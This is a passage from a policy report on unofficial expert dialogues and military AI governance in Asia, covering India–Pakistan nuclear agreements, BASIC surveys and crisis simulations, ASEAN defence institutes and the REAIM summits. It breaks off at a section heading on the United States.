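Public evidence suggests that fail-safe reviews and cyber restraint have reached the same stage of uptake in Asia. Experts support them, at least in part, and some officials have heard the arguments for them. But the fail-safe meetings have been going on for only two years. Even in the United States, which had done a fail-safe review before, more than four years passed between Nunn's 2020 proposal and the end of the review.

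### Does it matter if rivals cannot see the results?

That depends on the danger. If a review leads a country to repair a faulty warning system, its rival is safer even if it never learns of the repair. Reviews are less useful when the trouble comes from what a rival is doing, as in the Taiwan example. The two proposals would work quite differently in the four situations that the 2021 study describes:

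| Danger | Limits on cyber operations | Fail-safe review |
|---|---|---|
| Spying inside core NC3 | Would forbid it, if both sides complied | Might find an intruder but could not stop new attempts |
| Spying in shared systems | Would help if each side knew which systems to avoid | Could recommend separating nuclear and conventional networks |
| Attack on shared systems in a conventional war | Might lapse once fighting began | Could recommend backup communications |
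| Malfunction mistaken for an attack | Would help little | Could correct the fault or allow more time to check it |

Secrecy is a more serious problem when a review recommends something that a rival can see but not understand. Backup command posts, for instance, may prevent a panicked decision after a communications failure, but a rival may suspect that their owner wants to keep fighting after striking first. One Chinese participant in the 2021 study warned that China would see a threat in any measure meant to offset the other side's nuclear capability, and recommended isolated networks and backups that only improved a country's own defences. The Soviet Dead Hand was also meant to keep nuclear command working after an attack, but few people would find its use of automation reassuring. A badly designed review could similarly recommend more automation.

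The Pakistani participants are therefore right that a secret review does little to build confidence. But a government could make parts of a review public without listing the weaknesses it found. It could announce that an independent team had finished the review, describe the questions the team asked about AI, and disclose a few changes that were safe to reveal. For instance, it might say that no warning program can raise the alert level by itself. Rivals couldn't verify this, but they could ask about it in official talks. The United States is in the best position to try this first, since it has completed a review and has good reason to update the part on AI.

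## India and Pakistan

*A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts the fighting of May 2025 as the sixth military crisis between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. USIP (2024), an American institute that studies conflict, notes that open talks between the two governments collapsed in 2016. Unofficial meetings are therefore one of the few places where Indians and Pakistanis can discuss nuclear danger together.

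India and Pakistan have two nuclear agreements that work. Track Two dialogue probably didn't produce either of them, which weakens them as precedents for using it to reach an agreement on AI.

### Two agreements from before the AI debate

In the older agreement, signed on 31 December 1988, each country promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The promise covers reactors, enrichment and fuel plants, and large stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, the two governments exchange the latitude and longitude of their sites, and by January 2025 they had done so 34 times without a break. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a study that draws on declassified documents and interviews, finds that both countries have complied in peace and in conflict.

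*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) traces the agreement to fear and to the leaders of the time. After Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, in June 1981, Pakistan began to worry about its own plants. Three years later it reportedly received intelligence of an Indian–Israeli plan to attack its enrichment site at Kahuta. India worried about the F-16 fighters that Pakistan was getting from the United States. Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, reportedly proposed the agreement in 1985. A large Indian military exercise in 1986–87 alarmed Pakistan and may have added urgency. Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's new prime minister, agreed to it in Islamabad.

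The best-known unofficial dialogues began too late to contribute. The Neemrana Dialogue, which brings together retired officials and scholars from the two countries, first met in 1991, and the Chaophraya and Ottawa dialogues began around 2009. Experts may have proposed the idea elsewhere in the 1980s, but the governments hardly needed them to, because a 1977 international treaty had already urged states to make such agreements.

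The other agreement, signed in October 2005, requires each country to warn the other before testing a ballistic missile. Neemrana had begun fourteen years earlier, so it could have influenced the agreement. But the two governments had already promised such warnings at a summit in Lahore in 1999, and the United States and the Soviet Union had made a similar agreement in 1988. Neemrana's members may have made the idea more familiar in both capitals, but these official precedents adequately explain the agreement.

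Rabia Akhtar and Ruhee Neog credit the 1988 agreement's long life to its narrow aims, and warn that adding to it could make it too cumbersome to use or too broad to enforce. Their warning is a problem for Track Two, because many of the experts' ideas about AI involve adding to the agreement. Akhtar and Neog also helped write a 2025 paper that sets out the case for extending it to cyberattacks.

### What 44 experts thought of new weapons

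That paper is part of a study by the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank that runs meetings between Indians and Pakistanis. The Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a British government office, paid for the study. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) combines a survey with two dialogues.

In July and August 2024 BASIC invited 109 specialists to rate eleven technologies, and 44 replied: 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 people from outside South Asia. For each technology, they judged how mature it was in each country and how it would affect the two countries' ability to prevent a crisis and to manage one. On the scale for these effects, 1 was very harmful, 4 neutral and 7 very helpful. The averages for preventing a crisis included these:

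| Technology | Indians | Pakistanis | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| AI for weapons | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| AI for command, communications and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Quantum technology for command and surveillance | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

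Repussard and colleagues stress that Pakistanis viewed almost every technology more negatively than Indians did, and suspect that people judge a weapon more favourably when their own country has it. The scores for missile defence and hypersonic missiles, where India leads, support this, but those for AI mostly do not. Indians and Pakistanis gave nearly the same scores for three of the four uses of AI. The half-point gap on the other, AI for weapons, means little in so small a sample, since the Indian average would have risen by almost as much if one of the 13 Indians had answered 7 instead of 1. AI may therefore be easier for the two countries to discuss than missile defence, at least while neither has a clear lead in it.

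Respondents also tended to have a lower opinion of technologies they considered more mature. They viewed quantum technology most favorably, perhaps because neither country has much of it yet. Information warfare was the only field in which each side thought the other was ahead.

The sample has weaknesses, which the study acknowledges. BASIC or its contacts already knew many of the respondents, and Pakistanis were much more likely to reply than Indians. Respondents could also skip questions, so some averages may be based on fewer people than the total number of respondents.

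### What the dialogues added

BASIC tested these results at a meeting in Manama, Bahrain, in November 2024, with experts and serving and former officials from both countries. Participants became less hopeful about quantum technology as they discussed it. One said that their country wanted the technology only to protect its own networks. A participant from the other country replied that it would also make cyberattacks easier. Participants also pointed out that the 1988 agreement does not mention cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

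Participants at Manama expected India and Pakistan's habit of restraint in a crisis to last, though they thought new technology would strain it. Six months later the two countries fought their most severe battle since 1971. Neither used nuclear weapons, so the participants' confidence was only partly misplaced.

At a meeting in Istanbul in February 2025, participants turned to remedies and strongly agreed that a human must always remain in the loop in nuclear command. They discussed having each government promise this without negotiating with the other. They also considered a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a promise not to use cyberattacks against nuclear command, and a hotline for AI and cyber incidents. A joint working group of engineers and policy specialists would keep studying the risks.

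Some participants thought the promise on human control was politically impossible unless the five permanent members of the UN Security Council made it first. China is another obstacle, because India says it develops many of these technologies in response to China, and a limit that reassured Pakistan could leave India more exposed to this stronger rival.

Adil Sultan and Hina Pandey, who helped write up the proposals, were unusually well connected. Sultan spent more than fourteen years in the Pakistani military organisation that manages the country's nuclear weapons, and Pandey was a consultant to the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry for over three years. Officials in both countries could easily have heard about the results, though Sultan, Pandey and their co-authors conceded that the proposals would be hard to carry out for now.

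### The channels that worked in May 2025

BASIC published the study in April 2025. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps across the border. Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks killed around 70 people, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). The two countries fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since becoming nuclear powers.

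The main direct channel was a telephone line between the two directors-general of military operations, senior army officers who usually deal with incidents along the border. The line was set up after the 1971 war, so it did not result from the recent dialogues. India says it used the line on 7 May to explain that it had hit only terrorist targets and would stop if Pakistan did not respond. Pakistan regarded the strikes as an escalation regardless of India's intent.

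*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) gives a timetable for the last day. At 9:15 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director-general tried to call his counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting. They spoke four hours later, at 1:15 p.m., a long delay when each country's missiles can reach the other within minutes. They agreed on a ceasefire in a further call at 3:30.

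American officials did much to persuade the two sides to stop fighting. Vice President JD Vance called Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, on 9 May to warn of a dramatic escalation. The next morning Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief and to India's foreign minister. An Indian newspaper reported that when Rubio passed on Pakistan's willingness to stop, the foreign minister answered that the offer had to come over the military hotline. President Donald Trump then announced the ceasefire before India did, and India's announcement did not mention the United States. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives Washington most of the diplomatic credit. The two armies made the deal over the hotline, but the officers who used it lacked the authority to offer a ceasefire on their own.

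None of the new measures proposed in the BASIC dialogues was in place. The Istanbul proposals were only three months old, too recent to judge fairly. Some of BASIC's proposals were older, including a hotline between the two countries' leaders and advance notice of cruise missile tests, and BASIC was still recommending both in May 2026.

The survey's respondents were at least right to worry about the use of AI in information warfare, which they had rated as the technology most harmful to crisis prevention. The fighting produced a flood of false reports, including deepfakes of Indian and Pakistani officials. Neog argues in *A Live-Streamed Crisis* that controlling the story has become paramount.

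McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. He found that Indians thought they had shown that their country could use conventional force without provoking a nuclear response, while Pakistanis thought their counterattack had disproved this. Both sides may take larger risks in the next crisis if they are confident that they controlled the last one.

### Two simulated wars in Bahrain

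In February 2026 BASIC brought Indian and Pakistani participants to Bahrain for two simulated crises, again with British government funding. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) describes a war between two invented states, Yellow, which resembles India, and Purple, which resembles Pakistan. Participants played their own side in one game and switched sides in the other.

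Each team had a leader, ministers, diplomats and an officer with a hotline to the other team. The games began with a bombing in Yellow's capital in August 2028 and a retaliatory Yellow airstrike on Purple two weeks later. BASIC had decided on the airstrike in advance, and some players objected. In each of four rounds, a team could take up to six diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions. Referees decided what happened, and nobody told the players which round would be the last.

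The referees also barred outside powers from intervening, because BASIC wanted to see how the two sides would manage without an American mediator. Missiles could be intercepted, but the referees ruled out accidents such as a missile hitting a school by mistake.

#### Playing their own side

Yellow first called Purple to say that its airstrike had not been aimed at the Purple state. Purple's officer replied that Purple would restore its sovereignty "come what may". Yellow then asked Blue, which represented the United States, to tell Purple that Yellow wanted to de-escalate. Purple's leader refused Blue's call, fearing that talking before retaliating would look weak.

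Purple then struck an army base and launched cyberattacks. It considered this a measured reply, but Yellow concluded that Purple had rejected a sincere offer, so it launched its own strikes and cyberattacks. In the last round, Purple refused to answer the hotline, attacked Yellow's command and surveillance systems, and announced plans to convene its nuclear command council. The game ended without a ceasefire.

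Both teams wanted to stop, but each wanted to do so just after a successful attack, when the other felt it had to retaliate.

#### Playing the other side

BASIC had hoped that swapping roles would help players understand their rival's fears. Instead, the players seem to have acted out their worst assumptions about the other country, and the fighting intensified. The officers spoke on the hotline in every round, but this did not slow the fighting.

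The most dangerous misunderstanding began late in the opening round, when Yellow, short of time, fired missiles at a Purple base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. Yellow's players had not meant to threaten Purple's nuclear forces, but Purple's defence minister took the attack as an attempt to destroy them. Purple later moved short-range nuclear weapons forward and set off a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse over a Yellow city. Each side bombed the other's oil refineries.

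In the final round the teams agreed on a ceasefire. Players on both teams said they had done enough to claim victory at home, and some had begun to fear the crisis itself more than the enemy. Wheeler and colleagues particularly emphasise this fear, but the chance to claim victory seems at least as important, since players on both teams cited it. Even then, a Yellow minister wanted "one more hit", and Yellow's defence minister admitted afterwards that the team had suspected a bluff.

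#### Drones, lies and AI

AI played no recorded part in either game. Players used drones against bases and refineries but treated them much like missiles. Disinformation had a larger effect. Purple planted a false story that nuclear missile submarines from Red (China) had arrived at one of Purple's ports, and Yellow's hotline officer thought a nuclear attack might be imminent. The story may have helped bring about the ceasefire by frightening Yellow, but it could as easily have provoked an attack. A deepfake could spread a similar story, but the games did not test whether that would make it more convincing.

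### What the games can and cannot show

BASIC had observers in each room of the simulation, so they knew that Yellow had chosen the air base in haste while Purple was treating the choice as a deliberate nuclear threat. In a real crisis nobody can observe both sides at once, and participants may later misremember what they intended. The episode is good evidence that experienced people can misread each other's intentions. It also supports the older warning about entanglement, since the misreading arose from a base that served both nuclear and conventional missions.

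The games cannshow how likely such a mistake is, or what Modi or Pakistan's army chief would do. The players had a few hours, little intelligence and no real cities at risk. BASIC had also decided that the war would start, and had removed the mediator who helped end the real one.

Two games are also too few to show why one ended in a ceasefire, because the roles, the use of the hotline and the level of nuclear danger all differed between them. Swapping roles may have made peace easier, because nobody had to defend their own country's honour. The other game might also have reached a ceasefire with a fifth round.

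After discussions with the players, BASIC made six recommendations:

- Train crisis managers to explain their actions, admit how these may look to the other side, and offer reassurance.
- Create hotlines between the leaders and between their national security advisers, and connect the navies and air forces as well as the armies.
- Revive a 1950 code against warmongering in the press, support independent fact-checking and discourage the spread of deepfakes.
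- Have experts and retired officials from both countries study past crises together.
- Expand Track Two, include younger experts, and use it to examine new technologies.
- Bring the existing agreements up to date, add new ones on cyberattacks and incidents at sea, and restore the Indus Waters Treaty, a river-sharing agreement that India suspended in April 2025.

The advice on reassurance has the weakest support. No one tried reassuring messages in either game, so BASIC saw only what happened without them. Nicholas Wheeler, the lead author, had been writing about this kind of empathy since at least 2008 and would probably have recommended it whatever happened in the games. Wheeler and colleagues leave to future work how much their proposals would have changed the outcome.

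A leaders' hotline also works only if the leader being called is willing to answer. During a crisis in February 2019, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, tried to speak to Modi. Modi's office replied that he was not available at that hour, according to the memoir of the Indian envoy who received the request.

Under the sixth recommendation, which is more practical, the two countries would give notice of tests of cruise missiles, hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, and promise not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command. The 1988 agreement does not protect command centres, so the Indian missiles that landed near Pakistan's in May 2025 did not break it. But a ban on cyberattacks would be much harder to check than a list of buildings, and participants in Istanbul doubted that either government would rely on such a ban in an intense crisis.

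British funding allowed BASIC to choose subjects that the Indian and Pakistani governments might not have sponsored. It also meant that ministries in New Delhi and Islamabad had less reason to read the results, because they had not paid for them. BASIC states that its conclusions do not directly reflect British policy.

### What the two governments say about military AI

The two governments disagree on autonomous conventional weapons. Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. India has opposed negotiating a binding treaty as premature, and in December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. Each position matches the country's interests fairly well. Pakistan would gain from rules that limited a richer rival, while India does not want to give up technology that China is free to develop.

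India and Pakistan are much closer on nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly argued for letting a machine decide to use them. India's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision for a political council, and in Pakistan it belongs to a National Command Authority under the prime minister. An August 2026 count by Jensen and colleagues includes both countries among the seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form. The other five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so the condition that some participants set in Istanbul has largely been met.

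India and Pakistan should therefore be able to agree on a shared statement on human control, and they could copy the wording that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping used in 2024. But they do not appear to have made one, or to have agreed on any other step on military AI since the fighting in May 2025. Their old reasons for avoiding each other still apply. Such a statement would also do little about fast conventional missiles, which were the main danger in that fighting.

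The BASIC proposals have reached officials, some of whom attended the talks in Manama, but neither government has adopted them. Pakistani experts have separately discussed with Americans a fail-safe review of AI, which would not require India's agreement. The oldest arrangements have been the most durable. India and Pakistan still exchange lists of their nuclear sites, although participants in the Bahrain meetings complained that the lists leave out new facilities.

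## Expert bodies attached to official forums: ASEAN and REAIM

When a government doesn't adopt a proposal from a Track Two meeting, outsiders usually can't tell whether officials rejected it or never read it. Two groups of experts partly avoid this problem because they have a formal route to governments. Southeast Asia's defence institutes report to the region's defence ministers, and a commission of experts advised the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments adopted little from either group that they had not already accepted.

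### How ASEAN's defence institutes reach ministers

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members, none of which has nuclear weapons. Their defence ministers meet as a group and also in a larger forum, ADMM-Plus, with Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

The Track Two Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI) advises these ministers. At its meetings, each institute presents its views and recommendations, and the participants agree on a joint report. The chair sends the report to senior defence officials, who pass it to the ministers "for consideration". The ministers do not have to accept or reject anything in it.

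NADI met in Pattaya, Thailand, from 26 to 29 August 2025 to discuss AI in defence. Its *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) lists representatives from nine countries. Cambodia is not among them, perhaps because it had fought Thailand along their border the month before.

A Thai major general chaired the meeting, and eight of the twelve presenters were military officers. Of the other four, three worked for defence colleges or a defence ministry's institute, and one, Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman of the RSIS school in Singapore, came from an ordinary university. Ideas from such a group should reach officials easily, but its members are unlikely to recommend anything their ministries would dislike. This is an extreme case of the "autonomy dilemma" that Kraft saw in Asian dialogues 25 years earlier.

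### What the experts recommended in Pattaya

The presenters disagreed about whether AI needed a new institution. A brigadier general from the Indonesian armed forces' research centre wanted a permanent working group under the ministers to draft regulations and ethical standards. Adam Leong Kok Wey, of Malaysia's National Defence University, preferred to add AI to the work of the existing ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, which would avoid duplication.

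They also disagreed about how strict the rules should be. An admiral from Indonesia's defence university wanted a binding code with limits on military operations. Malaysia's defence institute wanted common guidelines first and binding policies later. Abdul Rahman asked only for better use of existing bodies, more contact between defence officials and ASEAN's civilian AI group, and trials of AI in tasks other than combat. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar said that ASEAN's habit of deciding by consensus preserves trust but can slow the adoption of strong policies.

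Consensus weakened these proposals in the joint report. The report recommends both a "Code of Responsible Military AI", the name the Indonesian brigadier used, and a "Defence AI Code of Practice", which a researcher from Brunei had suggested. It doesn't explain how the two would differ or describe either as binding. It omits the permanent working group. It keeps the centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats, but only as something that ministers "could look into", and the same sentence also recommends using the existing cyber bodies.

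The report also recommends a long-term roadmap for AI in defence, closer work with companies and foreign partners, and more use of AI in joint projects such as defence education.

### The ministers had spoken first

Six months before Pattaya, on 26 February 2025, the defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in Penang, Malaysia. In the text published by ASEAN (2025), they promised to use AI responsibly, declared that accountability "can never be transferred to machines" and recognised a need for safeguards, including human judgement and control over the use of force. They also promised to narrow the technological gap between member states, cooperate through the cyber bodies and encourage the ADMM-Plus working groups to take up AI.

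The table compares the experts' advice with this earlier statement and with the declaration the ministers adopted in Kuala Lumpur two months after Pattaya (ASEAN, 2025).

| Experts' advice, August 2025 | Ministers, February 2025 | Ministers, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Write codes for military AI | Promised responsible use, without a code | No code |
| Consider a centre for AI threat intelligence | Favoured exchanging information, without a centre | No centre |
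| Put AI on the agenda of the cyber bodies | Already promised | Adopted guidelines and a roadmap for the cyber network |
| Use AI in the working groups' projects | Already encouraged | No new step on AI |
| Work with companies and foreign partners | Already included partners, but not companies | No new step on AI |
| Draw up a roadmap for AI in defence | No roadmap | No AI roadmap |

Much of the advice therefore repeated what ministers had already said. The codes, the threat centre and the AI roadmap went further, but the ministers adopted none of them in October.

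The experts knew that the ministers had acted first. The meeting's subtitle was "Potential and Challenges for ADMM Cooperation", and presenters from Laos and Brunei discussed the ministers' February statement at length. The researcher from Brunei said it underlined transparency and "human-in-the-loop" oversight, but neither term appears in the text, which refers more loosely to measures related to human judgement and control. In *AI in Defence*, a commentary published on the last day of the meeting, Abdul Rahman (2025) also started from the statement and argued that it was time for ASEAN's armed forces to consider what to do next.

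An earlier NADI meeting might have helped inspire the February statement, but the ministers did not mention one. They cited a 2024 United Nations resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Those two countries also founded the REAIM summits, so ideas from the summits probably reached ASEAN's ministers through the UN before NADI met in Pattaya. The line about machines is almost identical to wording that a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons adopted in 2019.

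In October the ministers noted NADI's role in providing "relevant inputs and recommendations". This is weak evidence that they used the Pattaya report, because they mentioned NADI's annual meeting but not Pattaya. They may also have received the report too late. In 2026 officials were already reviewing the draft declaration in June, about four months before ministers met, according to Bernama's *Philippines Finalises Asean 2026 Defence Initiatives*. If the 2025 timetable was similar, most of the October text was written before the Pattaya meeting.

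The ministers' 2026 meetings were a fairer test. The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025) reported that the Philippines, which chaired them, had named AI as a key area for the year. The meetings ended in Cebu on 29 October, and AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) describes an exchange of views on geopolitics and regional security but no decision on AI. Such a short news report could easily have left out a paragraph in a declaration, but it would probably have mentioned a regional code for military AI. Singapore now chairs the ministers' meetings and could take up the Pattaya proposals in 2027.

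### Little about nuclear weapons

Almost none of this addresses nuclear risk. The Pattaya report does not mention nuclear weapons. In February 2025 the ministers noted a need to assess how AI might affect "non-proliferation and disarmament efforts", but none of their four commitments deals with the subject. A joint statement that ADMM-Plus ministers adopted on 1 November 2025 (ASEAN, 2025) does not mention AI, and it refers to nuclear weapons only by naming the treaty that bans them from Southeast Asia.

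That treaty helps to explain the silence. ASEAN's members have no nuclear command systems to protect, and their armed forces have more immediate uses for AI in disaster relief, border surveillance and tracking ships. But four nuclear-armed states attend ADMM-Plus: China, India, Russia and the United States. ASEAN could put AI and nuclear command on its agenda if ASEAN's members agreed. Doing so would risk a quarrel in a forum they value for practical cooperation, and they have no obvious way to make the four states respond.

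The experts at Pattaya could also have made a more modest proposal, to use the direct communications link between ASEAN defence ministers when a military AI system misidentifies a fishing boat. Chinese and European experts had studied this kind of accident, and the ministers had warned in February that AI could cause miscalculation and lower the threshold for conflict. ASEAN already has the link and supports rules for unplanned encounters between ships and aircraft. The proposal would not have required a new institution or any discussion of nuclear forces. The joint report mentions confidence-building measures only as an area where ASEAN should promote the use of AI.

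### The REAIM summits and their Global Commission

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to bring governments, companies and researchers together on military AI. Each summit produced a voluntary text that governments could endorse. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the totals:

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
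| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Fewer than half of the 85 states that attended at A Coruña endorsed the result. South Korea co-hosted the first summit, hosted the second and helped prepare the third. Japan endorsed the first two texts, but India endorsed neither. Pakistan co-hosted one of the consultations before A Coruña.

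After the first summit, the Dutch government set up the Global Commission on REAIM, a group of experts chaired by Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister. Its final report, published in September 2025, made five core recommendations. It advised governments to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. It also advised them to conclude a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, establish a permanent dialogue, and create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and skills.

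According to RSIS, several paragraphs of the A Coruña text reflect the recommendations on law and human responsibility. The text omits the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network, but it follows the commission's three broader principles, which concern international law, systematic design and testing, and support for the informed judgement of people who develop or use military AI.

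The A Coruña text covers two of the commission's five recommendations, compliance with international law and human responsibility, but it would probably have done so without the commission. Governments had included compliance with international law in the Seoul text a year before the commission reported, and the principle of human responsibility was older still. The commission's report may have improved the details.

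The other three recommendations would have required governments to do something new. A treaty would have bound their nuclear policies, while a permanent dialogue and a network would have needed staff and money. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new institutions. That seems likely, especially since the UN General Assembly had already called for three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Governments could point to those talks as a dialogue, though they are a poor replacement for a permanent one.

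### The nuclear sentence from Seoul to A Coruña

The summits had addressed nuclear weapons before the commission reported. The Seoul text called for human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This distinctive wording comes from the commitment that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022, so it reached the summit from official policy.

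The Seoul sentence was therefore broader than the Lima statement of two months later, which covered only the decision itself. The commission's later proposal was closer to Lima in scope but would have made the principle law. The A Coruña text came after the experts' advice but contains neither the Seoul sentence nor the commission's version, so it is weaker on this subject than the Seoul text.

RSIS says this is unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. As evidence, it cites the vote on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems. Every nuclear-armed state, including China, India, Pakistan and the United States, voted against the resolution or abstained.

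This better explains why there is no treaty than why the sentence disappeared. The United States had endorsed the Seoul text, which included the sentence, and by August 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised human control in some form. Most of these governments evidently accept the principle when they choose the wording. They may have opposed the UN resolution because of its other provisions, or because states without nuclear weapons were trying to supervise those that have them.

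The organisers of the A Coruña summit may have dropped the sentence to attract more signatures, though neither China nor the United States endorsed the text. Or states without nuclear weapons may have wanted it removed, since some of them think that requiring a human decision makes nuclear use look legitimate. Only a drafting record could show who objected, and the negotiators have not published one.

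The commission had advantages that most Track Two groups lack: a summit host had created it, a former foreign minister led it, and it reported five months before governments met. It still could not persuade those governments to keep a sentence that more than 60 states had accepted in 2024. By then the United States' relations with China had worsened, as had its relations with Europe, partly over Greenland. The summit also took place later than planned, and RSIS thinks some momentum was lost in the meantime. This fits Capie's argument, made about older Asian networks, that good ideas also need favourable circumstances.

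### What officials said before A Coruña

The organisers also asked governments for their views in advance. In 2025 they held five regional consultations, including one in Seoul in May for Asia and the Pacific and one in Islamabad in June for West Asia and the Middle East. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the discussions, which brought officials together with companies, academics and civil society groups. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, by Yasmin Afina, who attended all five consultations, summarises the discussions. South Korea and Spain, which hosted the second and third summits, paid for the study.

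Governments across the regions reported writing or revising AI strategies since 2024 and trying out better ways to buy and review AI systems. Participants worried that armed groups would obtain military AI and that AI would speed up escalation, including in conflicts involving nuclear-armed states. They also mentioned insecure supply chains and the combination of AI with cyber operations. They most wanted practical guidance, since they thought the summits had already produced plenty of principles.

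Afina's roughly 70-page report has less than a page on AI in nuclear command, placed among the views of companies, academics and civil society groups. Officials may have said more about it elsewhere in the meetings. But if it had been a priority for many governments, the report would probably have had a section on it among the national views too.

Some observers blamed the poor result at A Coruña on competition from the UN, where the General Assembly has discussed military AI since 2024. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves, to bring the summits' ideas to more countries. But Afina reports from the consultations that many states preferred the UN to outside initiatives as a place for governments to deliberate, which casts doubt on RSIS's judgement. The two sponsors may have seen the UN talks as an addition to the summits,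 while other governments may have thought the talks made another summit text unnecessary.

One recommendation from the consultations did lead directly to a new practice. Participants in 2024 asked for a simulated exercise, and UNIDIR ran one at each meeting in 2025. Participants used a fictional scenario to work out how to buy AI systems responsibly and respond when something goes wrong. UNIDIR could make this change itself, without asking any government to limit its weapons.

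Afina also writes that South Korea "crystallized" the views from the 2024 consultations in the Seoul text. South Korea helped to organise those consultations and hosted the summit, so its officials could use what they heard. That explanation does not apply to the nuclear sentence, whose wording was already circulating in 2022.

### A dialogue with no ministers to report to

Unlike NADI, the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue includes China, Russia and the United States, and regularly addresses nuclear weapons. But it has no regional body to which it can send recommendations, because Northeast Asia has no counterpart to ASEAN's defence ministers' meeting.

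The dialogue compensates by inviting officials. *What Era Are We In?* (Ryan, 2025) is an account of its 35th meeting, held in Singapore in September 2025, published by the University of California institute that runs the dialogue. According to this account, those present included an American deputy assistant secretary of state, a Russian ambassador-at-large and senior diplomats from Japan, South Korea and China. North Korea has a standing invitation but has not come since 2016.

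The participants discussed Taiwan, tariffs and whether the United States would risk one of its cities to defend an ally. One South Korean cited a poll in which 75 per cent of the public supported acquiring nuclear weapons. A Japanese participant suggested that Japan would follow if South Korea acquired them. Towards the end they returned to confidence-building measures, and Ryan describes this as one of the more hopeful discussions. Ryan does not mention any discussion of AI.

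Officials at this meeting could hear a Chinese or Russian reaction immediately, unlike officials reading a report from Pattaya. They could also take an idea home without waiting for eleven governments to agree on it. But the idea would then depend on those individual officials. If an American diplomat moved to another post, a successor would have no joint recommendation to consult, and outsiders would have no text to compare with later policy.

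## What armed forces and defence ministries have put into practice

In May 2026, generals at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence summit in Singapore, joined experts in warning that AI could make a crisis more dangerous. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands a Pakistani army corps and the army's rocket force, said that AI speeds up military decisions until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". He expected people to act irrationally as a result. General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, called AI a huge escalation risk, but said that armed forces were already using it and would continue to do so.

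The Next Web's report on the panel, *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, attributes the same warning to Chinese officers, but the only Chinese remarks it quotes are about nuclear policy. Major General Meng Xiangqing proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. The summit produced no agreement on military AI.

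Zakria would be among those making fast decisions in a war with India, so he has good reason to care about the problem. But a general who fears that AI leaves too little time to decide can either slow down his own software or buy faster software to keep up with the enemy's. Most of the public evidence points to the second response.

### Principles, rules and practice

The table separates principles from rules that bind officials, and both from what the forces do.

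| State | Principle | Binding rule | Known testing, training or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control of nuclear use, human judgement over other force | Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, with a rewrite ordered in June 2026 | AI in planning strikes on Iran, autonomy tests on fighter aircraft |
| China | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" | Export ban on civilian drones for military use; rules for its own forces unclear | Drone swarms in training, AI on imaging satellites |
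| India | Human judgement and oversight of autonomous weapons | Unclear; evaluation guidelines since 2024 | Automated air defence, tests of loitering munitions |
| Pakistan | Meaningful human control, preferably under a treaty | Unclear | AI-enabled air exercise in February 2026 |
| South Korea | Human control, in the 2024 Seoul summit text | Unclear; the civilian AI law exempts defence | Trial army brigade with drones and robots |

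### The United States

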